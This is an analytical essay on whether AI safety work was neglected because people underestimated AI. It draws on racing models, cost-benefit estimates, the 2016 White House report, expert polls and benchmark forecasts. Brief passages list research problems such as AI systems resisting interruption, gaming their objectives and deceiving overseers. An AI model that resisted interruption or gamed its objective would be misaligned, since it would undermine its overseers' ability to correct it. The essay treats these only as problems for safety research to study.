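# Was AI safety work neglected because people underestimated AI?

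## The claim, the rival explanations and how to test them

AI safety work is research, policy or engineering that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI rather than to make it more capable. Societies have put far less effort into it than into AI itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety and calls the underinvestment "colossal". The economist Charles Jones told his own business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that the right level of spending is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

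One explanation for the neglect of AI safety work is that hardly anyone in a position to act believed powerful AI was near. If so, the neglect should ease as AI visibly improves. Other possible causes are optimism about how AI will turn out, competition, the belief that early work achieves nothing, and reluctance to raise an odd-sounding subject. Neglect from these causes could continue even after people come to believe that powerful AI is near.

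Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Surveys of researchers more often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Many authors instead write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking, or superintelligence, which would go well beyond that. A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the word more narrowly to mean the time left before AI has "truly transformative effects on the world".

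Underestimation means expecting AI to reach a capability later than it does, or to be less capable by a given date than it turns out to be. Nobody can establish this until the capability has appeared or the date has passed, so a forecast of transformative AI in 2060 cannot yet be called an underestimate. Neglect means doing less safety work than the size of the risk justifies, and the amount of work can be measured in papers, money, staff and institutions. Calling low spending neglect therefore depends on a judgement about the risk, and someone who thinks the risk is tiny would not call it that.

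### The chain and who relies on it

The claim is that people doubt transformative AI is near, so they judge its risks remote, and therefore they fund and do little safety work and ask little of their governments. The reasoning in a 2016 White House report was roughly the same.

Writers assume the chain more often than they argue for it. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports one unnamed policy adviser's impression, as of June 2025, that Congress mostly did not believe AI companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. This evidence is second-hand, and the supplement then gives a rather different diagnosis, that nearly everyone in power imagines somebody else will solve the problem. An article in TIME on the risks of AGI put "taking AGI seriously" first among its remedies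 for Washington, which makes sense only if disbelief is a large part of the obstacle.

Other authors discuss a prediction based on the same reasoning, that people will respond to AI's dangers as its abilities become clearer. *People will try to make ASI* responds to the objection that if AI is going to be dangerous by some date, the danger will be obvious years earlier, and people will then stop building stronger systems. Matthew Barnett argues for a milder version at length in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. Writing just after President Biden's executive order on AI, he credited the new official attention mainly to impressive language models rather than to campaigners, and predicted that regulation would tighten as capabilities grew.

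*Overconfident Pessimism* describes scientists who agree that the future is very hard to predict and then state confidently that some technology is more than fifty years away. According to the essay, they see no way to solve the problem and mistake their own ignorance for information about its difficulty. If this mistake is common, doubt about AI could be widespread without being based on any model of progress.

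Each step in the argument can fail independently. First, people who think AI is far off may still be concerned about it now. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing today. Someone may also expect AI soon but think it safe, or think it dangerous and still do nothing.

### What "root cause" could mean

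Here, "root cause" means the factor whose correction alone would have removed most of the neglect. People switch between three readings when they argue, and different evidence bears on each.

Doubt was *necessary* if the neglect would not have happened without it. Groups that expected AI soon but still neglected safety count against this. Doubt was *sufficient* if it would have caused the neglect even when every other factor favoured safety work. Doubters who worked on safety anyway count against this. Doubt was the *largest contributor* if removing it would have increased safety work more than removing any other single factor. No individual case can settle this, because it requires comparing the sizes of the factors' effects.

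The working definition is close to the necessary reading, but applies to most of the neglect rather than all of it. This is still a demanding standard, because doubt could be the largest cause of the neglect and not meet it.

### The rivals

Outcome optimism is the belief that advanced AI, whenever it comes, will probably turn out well without special effort. Growiec and Prettner list a range of expert estimates of the chance of doom, the lowest of which is about 1%, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning. They calculate that even at 1%, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. The calculation assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, which no real programme could achieve. Still, it suggests that ordinary optimism does not justify spending almost nothing, unless one also thinks the remedies would work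 poorly.

Barnett was hopeful because he thought that people think ahead and often take expert advice, that capabilities will grow noticeably over years, leaving time to study failures, and that people naturally care about AI not killing everyone. He gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His optimism is about society's response rather than the technology, and it depends on many other people staying vigilant. He also warned against complacency and said that the slow drift of AI systems' values over the long term was a problem that might go unsolved.

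The next rival explanation is weak incentives. *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early observation that reductions in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) are global public goods, so markets may undersupply them. Whoever pays for safety gets a small share of the benefit, and everyone else gets the rest free. Andrew Leigh made the same argument about both markets and governments in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), and added that most of the beneficiaries belong to future generations.

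Competition makes this worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, from 0 (indifference to who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

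When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and each knows its own capability, the formulas give a disaster risk of about 67%, and the risk is the same if they also know each other's.

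In this model, nobody doubts that AI is coming, yet developers still take few precautions. Armstrong and colleagues remarked that real developers in 2013 were close to the model's case of ignorance, since no one knew how hard AI would be to build. As working systems appear, developers learn where they stand. The model predicts that danger will then increase, whereas the doubt explanation predicts that it will decrease. The model's prediction deserves limited weight because it assumes that safety work slows development, and how much it does so in practice has to be measured.

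*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Such firms could have entirely accurate beliefs about timelines and risk and still race.

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) makes a careful case that early work on a distant risk may be of little use. Ord argued that because people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, specific research done far ahead may address the wrong risk, or the right one in the wrong way. Others might also have done the research anyway, or better tools might later have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. But he did not conclude that people should wait. He thought that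 building up a field or correcting its direction could be worth ten times as much if done early, and that some early research was needed to win academic credibility and to learn whether the risk was real.

This rival explanation overlaps with the claim that people underestimated AI. Ord based his discount on a gap of 25 to 35 years, taken from a survey of experts, so a shorter timeline would have made the discount smaller. The two explanations differ in the reason a person would give for neglecting safety work. Ord accepted that human-level AI might well arrive within a working lifetime, but he still advised against most specific research because of how useful he thought it would be, not because he dismissed the prospect of such AI.

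The last explanation is that people kept quiet about AI risk because others seemed calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, based this account in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. He reports that students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so each sees only calm faces.

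Yudkowsky argues that people in a smoky room don't only conform but also misread why they hesitate. They believe they stay because the fire may not be real, yet they walk out when an alarm rings, although an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. The alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. If he is right about AI, some apparent doubt is embarrassment, and people misreport their own motive without knowing it. He suggests a test in which you imagine giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, then imagine that everyone else gives it the same chance and approves of acting on it. If the second case feels very different, uncertainty about dates was not what held you back.

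He also describes a conference panel where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. When he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not manage within two years, the panel was silent at first, then gave two tentative answers. The anecdote comes from an interested party, but it raises the possibility, which the chain leaves out, that causation runs the other way and the social climate produces the stated doubt.

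Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, agreed with part of this but replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that concern can also build gradually. Climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons all drew serious precautions, and none of them seems to have had a single moment when worrying about it became acceptable.

### A simple model of the value of early work

The value of safety work today depends on three quantities multiplied together:

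value = (chance that transformative AI arrives within the period) × (chance of a bad outcome if it does) × (share of that chance which early work removes)

Multiplying this product by the size of the loss gives a value in money. Doubt lowers the estimated chance of arrival, outcome optimism lowers the estimated chance of a bad outcome, and the belief that early work is useless lowers the estimated share of the risk that such work removes. Racing and silence affect whether anyone does the work that is worth doing, so they are not part of the product.

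Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of arrival is 10%, the chance of a bad outcome after arrival is 10%, and a safety programme removes 1% of that risk. The programme then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the programme is worth $10 billion, and society should buy it at a price of $1 billion. If everyone came to think the chance of arrival was 50%, the programme's value would rise to $50 billion. A firm that captures a thousandth of the benefit would then gain $50 million instead of $10 million, which is still less than the $1 billion price. Even if arrival were certain, the firm would gain only $100 million.

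In general, correcting a belief can multiply the value by at most one divided by the starting probability, which is a factor of ten for somebody who began at 10% and a thousand for somebody who began at one in a thousand. So the strength of the doubt explanation depends on how low that starting probability was.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) helps show how much people would have to underestimate AI for that to explain the neglect. It weighs lost consumption today against the value of the lives that spending might save, and gives no weight to future generations. With a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP. At a 0.5% risk it is 8.3%, and at 0.1% it is zero, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. These risks correspond to the product of the first two terms above. Someone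 who gave AI a 5% chance of ending badly and a 10% chance of arriving within the decade would therefore support spending 8.3% of GDP. If the same person put the chance of arrival at 1%, the risk would be 0.05% and the best level of spending would be zero.

Deep doubt that advanced AI will arrive can thus make zero spending rational, as the chain requires. But so can deep optimism about its safety, since a 50% chance of arrival with a 0.1% chance of disaster gives the same product. We therefore can't tell from low spending alone which belief lies behind it. Both may well have been present, in which case correcting one would have changed little, because each was sufficient for neglect but not necessary.

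"AI is not near" can mean that the risk will arrive later or that the total risk is lower, and Jones's results also separate the two. In his model, the best annual spending is 16.9% of GDP if a 1% risk arrives in five years and 10.2% if it arrives in twenty, the longest delay he considered. Up to that limit, delay hardly excuses inaction if the total risk stays the same; only a belief that the total risk is lower does. These results assume that spending reduces the risk at least somewhat. When Jones drew the uncertain quantities at random ten million times, the best spending was zero in about a third of the draws, mostly where the risk was very small or very hard to reduce.

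### What should happen when timelines shorten

The explanations come apart when people start to expect AI sooner.

| Explanation | Prediction when timelines shorten | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Safety work rises soon afterwards, most among those whose beliefs moved most | Beliefs move and effort does not |
| Outcome optimism | Little changes until people see harm or accept arguments about danger; enthusiasm may grow | Effort rises among people who still expect good results |
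| Racing and uncaptured benefits | Voluntary precautions stay thin or get thinner; law, liability or public money can raise them | Firms add costly precautions unprompted as rivals close in |
| Early work is useless | Effort rises once researchers have relevant systems to study, whatever the forecast date | People with such systems in hand still defer |
| Silence | Private belief moves first; action follows when respected people speak up | Action tracks private belief closely all along |

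These tests don't separate the explanations as clearly as the table suggests. Better AI leads people to expect advanced AI sooner, but at the same time it gives researchers something to study, raises the reward for winning a race and makes worry more respectable. A rise in safety work after an impressive new system would therefore fit at least three rows of the table. Evidence is more telling when only people's beliefs change, as in an experiment, or when people's actions don't match their beliefs.

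Neglect also has to be measured relative to risk. If safety work triples while the risk that people ought to perceive grows fivefold, neglect has increased.

People can also change their beliefs about AI without changing their priorities, if the issue lacks salience, meaning the weight people give it when they set priorities. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that rapid progress will reliably make AI more salient, because near-misses seldom make national headlines, job losses may accumulate too slowly to look alarming in any one month, and investigators may trace a cyberattack to AI only after political attention has moved on. A shock that does get noticed may involve a marginal issue, such as deepfakes, and focus the debate on it. *Warning shots* (2026) takes the opposite view. It expects governments to act without needing a catastrophe first, and reports from its author's personal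 experience that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026.

Even if people give AI as much attention as it deserves, they may not focus on safety. *Whether governments will control AGI* expects states to step in as AI becomes visibly more capable because they will see it as a route to power. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* points out that people who grasp the dangers of advanced AI may also grasp its benefits. Someone hoping for a radically longer life, for example, might want advanced AI sooner despite the risks.

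The normal technology view, which doesn't fit neatly into the table, holds that AI will spread slowly and that governments will manage it as they did earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. People with this view can accept each new capability and still expect no sudden transformation, so impressive systems may not change their minds in the way the doubt explanation predicts.

### Neglect as a reason for extra effort

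People who choose causes by how much good an extra person can do often treat neglect as a reason to work on a problem. The first hundred researchers in a field usually find more easy problems than the next hundred, so a newcomer to a small field achieves more. AI safety has long been a standard example of a neglected problem. The strength of this argument for someone deciding today depends on why the field was small.

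If doubt about AI was the root cause, the argument that safety work is neglected will weaken as AI improves and newcomers arrive, so a person planning a thirty-year career should not assume that today's scarcity will last. Barnett reached a practical version of this conclusion. Because he expected substantial regulation by default, he urged effective altruists (people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good) to work on making it thoughtful, and to look for the particular problems that others would still miss. But a temporary shortage can make acting now more valuable if some of the work has to be finished before the newcomers arrive. Yudkowsky argued against waiting because once everyone agrees that AGI is close, alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) will no longer be neglected, and anyone who waited for that agreement will be too late to help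 much.

If racing was the cause, safety work is still scarce and the case for extra effort still holds, but showing firms better forecasts will not relieve the scarcity, because their incentives have to change. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue on safety research, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources and binding commitments can each help in some conditions. If silence was the cause, a few respected people speaking plainly might achieve more than a large research grant.

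Outcome optimism is the difficult case for the neglectedness argument. If the optimists are right that the chance of a bad outcome is tiny, then the field was small because there was little for it to do, and its small size is no reason to join it.

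## What doubters said before 2022

Well-known people who played down the dangers of advanced AI before 2022 mostly gave one or more of four reasons. They said such AI was too far away, it would probably turn out well, there was nothing useful to do about it yet, or talking about it distracted from harms AI was already causing. Only the first reason is a doubt about timelines, although people often based the others on it.

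Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classified the sceptics' positions, compared them with scepticism about other scientific claims and suggested ways to make AI researchers less sceptical. He was arguing against the sceptics, so his account of their motives needs checking against what they themselves said and wanted done.

### Too far away to work on

The best-known dismissal comes from Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview in Jezebel (*The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*), he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might be dying of pollution on Mars in a few hundred years, but working on that problem today would not be productive. He didn't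 know whether evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later, where he said he didn't object to other people forming committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

Ng said AI that could turn evil was "just so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He thought early work would be unproductive because such AI was distant, so a shorter timeline might have removed both objections. That makes him about the best evidence for the view that doubts about AI led people to neglect safety work. But in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he also called himself "wildly optimistic" about a society with machine intelligence built into it, and InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reports his view that the worst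 case was widespread unemployment. Someone with those opinions might have left safety research to others even if he had expected human-level AI within twenty years.

The Mars comparison also depends on the problem developing slowly. A Martian city would fill up over generations, and its inhabitants would notice the crowding long before it killed anyone. Waiting makes sense in that case, but much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI is that kind of problem.

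Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show that most experts were doubtful. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the survey quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

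| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni presented the poll results in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that most experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. He had then assumed that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and therefore no danger. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years", the most common answer, while publicly urging work on the problem. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* was Etzioni's main target, thought that the experts in his own survey had given too little weight to late arrival.

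Bostrom's survey, unlike Etzioni's, asked how human-level machine intelligence would affect humanity. According to Dafoe and Russell, he surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that it would be bad or catastrophic. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, reported that a fuller comparison by Dafoe and Russell found similar results on timing in the two surveys. Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom, stood by the need for data, and said that time would tell on the rest.

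The poll is still useful as a record of doubt, since 74 of 80 eminent researchers put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. But superintelligence is a higher threshold than transformative AI, and the poll doesn't show what the respondents thought anyone should do.

Etzioni also sat on the seventeen-member panel that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, which Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) released in September 2016. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. This was a rather modest claim, only about whether a threat was near, and a panel looking fourteen years ahead had little reason to consider what might happen in 2045. The White House cited the panel's work the following month, so that autumn's reassurances were not fully independent of each other.

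### The White House report

The fullest official statement of the doubters' position is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates American science policy, agreed with what it called a consensus of private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

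The council's doubts fit the explanation that AI safety work was neglected because people underestimated AI, but the council also gave a different argument. It wrote that the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks was to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they would bring. If the council was right, persuading officials that the danger was real would have changed almost nothing about their near- and medium-term policies.

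I think the argument needs a long timeline more than the council let on.

If officials had expected superintelligence by 2021, better privacy rules would not have been an obvious way to prepare, and a fifteen-year research programme would have finished too late. The danger would have to be far off for near-term policy to be the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified.

The council concluded that general AI was at least decades away, but its evidence better supported the view that nobody knew when it would arrive. The covering letter called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within twenty years. But a footnote put the range of expert opinion at 2030 to centuries away, and a later chapter cited a survey in which half the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. According to another footnote, technology forecasts looking more than ten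 years ahead had rarely been more accurate than a coin flip.

The council also knew about the recent progress. It noted that the best error rate on a popular image-recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, against 5% for humans, and that the pace had surprised experts. It classed such results as narrow AI, separated from general AI by "a broad chasm", and recalled that Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would win at chess within a decade, when it actually took forty years. The council's doubt despite this progress fits poorly with the prediction that visible progress removes doubt.

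In Recommendation 13, the council urged the government to give priority to basic and long-term AI research, on the grounds that firms underinvest in research whose benefits they can't keep. This meant AI research in general, not safety research in particular. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The council also quoted Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economic adviser, who said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

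The people most worried about superintelligence were fairly content with all this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had advised the White House against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain, and asked for technical research instead. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the policy recommendations on general AI reasonable. The two sides may have differed a great deal on how much to spend. Still, doubt alone cannot explain why the federal government had no rules for advanced AI in 2016, because a leading group that took superintelligence seriously was not asking for any.

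In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued that officials made weak recommendations on transparency because they underestimated AI. The council wanted openness about AI systems that state and local governments used with federal money, but Hibbard wanted it for all advanced AI. Compulsory disclosure by every developer of advanced AI is much easier to justify if the fears about AI are sound, so his proposal is a counterexample to the claim that the right policies were nearly the same either way.

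### The same doubt, different requests

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) collects the 161 public comments that the White House received before writing its report. Several organisations dismissed superintelligence and then made requests, so their letters are more informative than a quotation from an interview.

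| Organisation | Why superintelligence was not a pressing worry | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Most AI researchers were sceptical; success at narrow tasks had misled people | A funded discipline of AI safety engineering |
| AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Decades away, and might never happen | Research on making AI systems reliable |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm | Fears of killer robots were far-fetched and drowned out real ethical concerns | National ethical principles; approval procedures for AI research |
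| US Chamber of Commerce | AI works within limits that humans set | Scrutiny of how people misuse AI |
| Niskanen Center, a think tank | Unlikely soon; no measurable risk; developers were already attending to it | No alarming language from officials |
| American Action Forum, a think tank | Far beyond current technology, and perhaps unattainable | Few barriers to experimentation |

Organisations with similar views of superintelligence thus asked for anything from a new branch of engineering to as little regulation as possible. Their requests reflected the kind of organisation they were more than what they expected from AI. The scientific societies wanted research money and the American Action Forum wanted light regulation, and both would probably have wanted the same if they had expected superintelligence sooner.

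AAAI had doubts about superintelligence but still asked for safety work. In its letter, it complained of "false perceptions of threat", but it also called safety research urgent and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. Without relying on superintelligence, it argued that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, and that high-speed financial trading had already produced an arms race in decision-making. Safety engineering of this sort might not have solved the problem that worried Bostrom, which was a system cleverer than its overseers pursuing the wrong goal.

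Booz Allen's complaint about distraction depends on public concern being limited, so that attention to one danger leaves less for another. Yet its own list of present-day worries included systems that learn unethical behaviour because it helps them reach an overly narrow goal, which is close to a problem on the safety researchers' lists. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the choice between distant superintelligence and present social harms was false, and recommended tackling both. He blamed poor AI policy partly on private-sector salaries, which kept experts out of government. That obstacle would have existed regardless of when officials expected advanced AI to arrive.

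Optimists usually complained that people worried about AI were forgetting its benefits. Etzioni objected that gloomy predictions overlooked the medical errors and car accidents that AI might prevent. Dafoe and Russell answered that engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. The Chamber of Commerce went further, claiming that AI stays within human limits. If that were true, rogue AI would not be a concern on any timeline. In its letter, MIRI took the opposite view on this point, fearing machines that pursue their programmed goals all too well when those goals are not quite what people intended.

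### From "distant" to "no work now"

A doubter who concludes from AI's distance that nobody should work on its safety now needs all of the following premises:

- Dangerous AI is at least T years away.
- Making it safe will take L years, and L is smaller than T.
- Work done now would achieve little, so waiting costs little.
- People will notice when about L years remain, and will start then.

If all four hold, the work can wait for T − L years. Ng guessed hundreds of years, so if T is 200 and the research takes thirty years, society has 170 years to spare. The survey the White House cited gave even odds by 2040, which made T 24 years in 2016 and meant the work should have begun six years earlier. People called both of these "distant". Etzioni's category of "more than 25 years" would include an expert who expected superintelligence in thirty years as well as one who expected it in three hundred,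 though only the second could reasonably infer that the work can wait.

In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to think. They still wanted research to start immediately, because they expected the research and coordination to take several decades. Russell argued more generally in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the right time to start worrying depends on how long a solution takes as well as when the problem arrives. He replaced Ng's comparison with one in which humanity is planning to move to Mars without having considered what it will breathe there.

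Uncertainty about T strengthens this reply. Someone whose best guess is 60 years might still see a 10% chance of 25 years or less. If the safety work takes 25 years and starts today, that person should expect roughly a 10% chance that it won't be finished in time, and any delay raises that chance. So a best guess of 60 years doesn't justify waiting until year 35 to start.

Dafoe and Russell used the example of nuclear energy to show how badly experts can misjudge when a technology will arrive. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the neutron chain reaction. The White House's story about Simon and chess illustrates the opposite error, a prediction that was too early. The two anecdotes don't establish how often experts err in each direction, but both are reasons not to rely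 on any single date.

The same reply to Etzioni argued that if we should ignore catastrophes more than 25 years away, we should ignore climate change too. This shows that distance in time is not a sufficient reason to ignore a risk. It is a weaker objection to Ng's view, because he could answer that climate scientists know which emissions to cut, whereas he saw no equivalent task for AI.

By the summer of 2016, though, other researchers thought that they did see one. Bostrom's submission to the White House named four topics that he called ready to start on:

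- keeping a learning system on course when human feedback is scarce;
- making sure that a system does not resist interruption;
- preventing it from gaming its objective by taking it too literally;
- working out what users want without asking them directly.

He could cite published work on each. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, told the White House that public money could help researchers deal with such problems early instead of reacting to serious trouble later. Researchers therefore already had work they could do, contrary to the claim that there was "nothing to do yet." That work still might not help with the systems that eventually arrived, because Ord's argument that early work may aim at the wrong target applied to all four topics.

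### Waiting for a signal

Some prominent people have assumed that the world will notice general AI coming in time. President Obama said in a 2016 *Wired* interview that it was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show it was approaching. If it came in three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". He was relying both on general AI being distant and on warning signs appearing early enough for people to find a solution.

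The National Science and Technology Council tried to say what the warning would look like. Researchers at its workshops had proposed three kinds of milestone:

- success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all of a person's routine housecleaning;
- a single method that could do work which had previously needed several;
- a solution to a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others. A model that learned to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

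The council recommended that officials track such milestones at home and abroad, and that companies tell the government when one was likely soon. None of these recommendations covered what to do after reaching a milestone. The council also saw that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make tracking harder.

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near. He expected the signs to be ambiguous enough for people to explain away, and he expected no development in AI to serve as an alarm before it was too late. He also didn't think people could rely on experts' sense of how far off AGI was, because even those about to succeed may not know it. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident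 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

Yudkowsky chose those cases because they are surprising, so they don't show how often inventors are wrong. His argument that the signs would be open to dispute has held up better. Language models have since gone well beyond the council's translation example, but they improved gradually. Officials never reached a particular day when they had to conclude that general AI was near, so a government waiting for its milestones could have kept waiting in good faith.

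A weakness of the essay is that if sceptics will dispute every sign, including worthless ones, their disputing a particular sign is no evidence that they are wrong. Yudkowsky's argument can't show that AI is close, but it does show that "we will act when it is close" is a plan only if somebody names the trigger and the action in advance.

If he is right, the explanation based on doubt also needs amending. Obama and the council believed both that AI was far off and that its approach would be obvious. Someone could correct the first belief at any time, even if no obvious sign of AI's approach had appeared.

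### Stated reasons and real ones

People who compile quotations tend to pick vivid ones. Ng's remark about Mars became famous partly because it is a good line. The White House's 161 comments include one from a citizen who asked whether officials had seen *Terminator* and another from someone who welcomed his new artificial overlords, so an editor could quote selectively from them to make the country look either complacent or frightened. MIRI warned that its own selection left out important nuance. A larger gap is that thousands of AI researchers neglected safety without ever explaining why, and the few who explained themselves in public may not have been typical.

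People's stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. The ACM group worried openly that exaggerated beliefs about AI would lead to disappointment and a backlash against AI research, and AAAI did not want fear to curtail research. Scientists with that concern had a motive to call superintelligence remote whatever they privately thought, and Ng's employer was investing in the technology he was defending. This does not show that they were insincere. Etzioni's poll is some evidence that the doubt was real, because the Fellows answered anonymously and had little to gain by pretending.

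But even sincere doubt may make no difference if the doubter has other reasons to neglect safety. To find out which reason mattered, an interviewer would have had to ask Ng whether he would join the committee if the machines were fifteen years away.

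## How far forecasts fell short of AI progress

The doubters of the last decade made few predictions that can be checked yet. Ng guessed that the machines he had in mind were hundreds of years away, which only their earlier arrival could refute. None of the eighty Fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right, since it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026. Of those Fellows, 54 answered "more than 25 years", which can't be checked until superintelligence arrives or 2041 passes.

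Measuring how much people underestimated AI requires forecasts of a specific result by a specific date. Most such forecasts are about benchmarks, sets of test questions researchers use to compare AI systems, and few were made before 2021.

### Mathematics, the largest surprise

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. The first forecasts were for the end of June 2022. He later discussed the results in a conference talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

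| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to professional level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version (classifying images altered to mislead the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters were 90% sure of. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they started. They expected about 52% by June 2025, and AI reached that level roughly three years early. Steinhardt had thought even their 2025 forecast was aggressive.

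The forecasters were partly unlucky, because a research group released the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts fell due. One day's delay would have made them look much better. The prizes also averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark, so some entrants may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, which means the group had given only about a one in four chance of a higher score in 2026.

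Steinhardt suspected that typical machine learning researchers would have done even worse, but nobody had recorded their predictions in advance. His own forecasts improved quickly. In July 2022 he predicted the scores for June 2023, and the actual scores were at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

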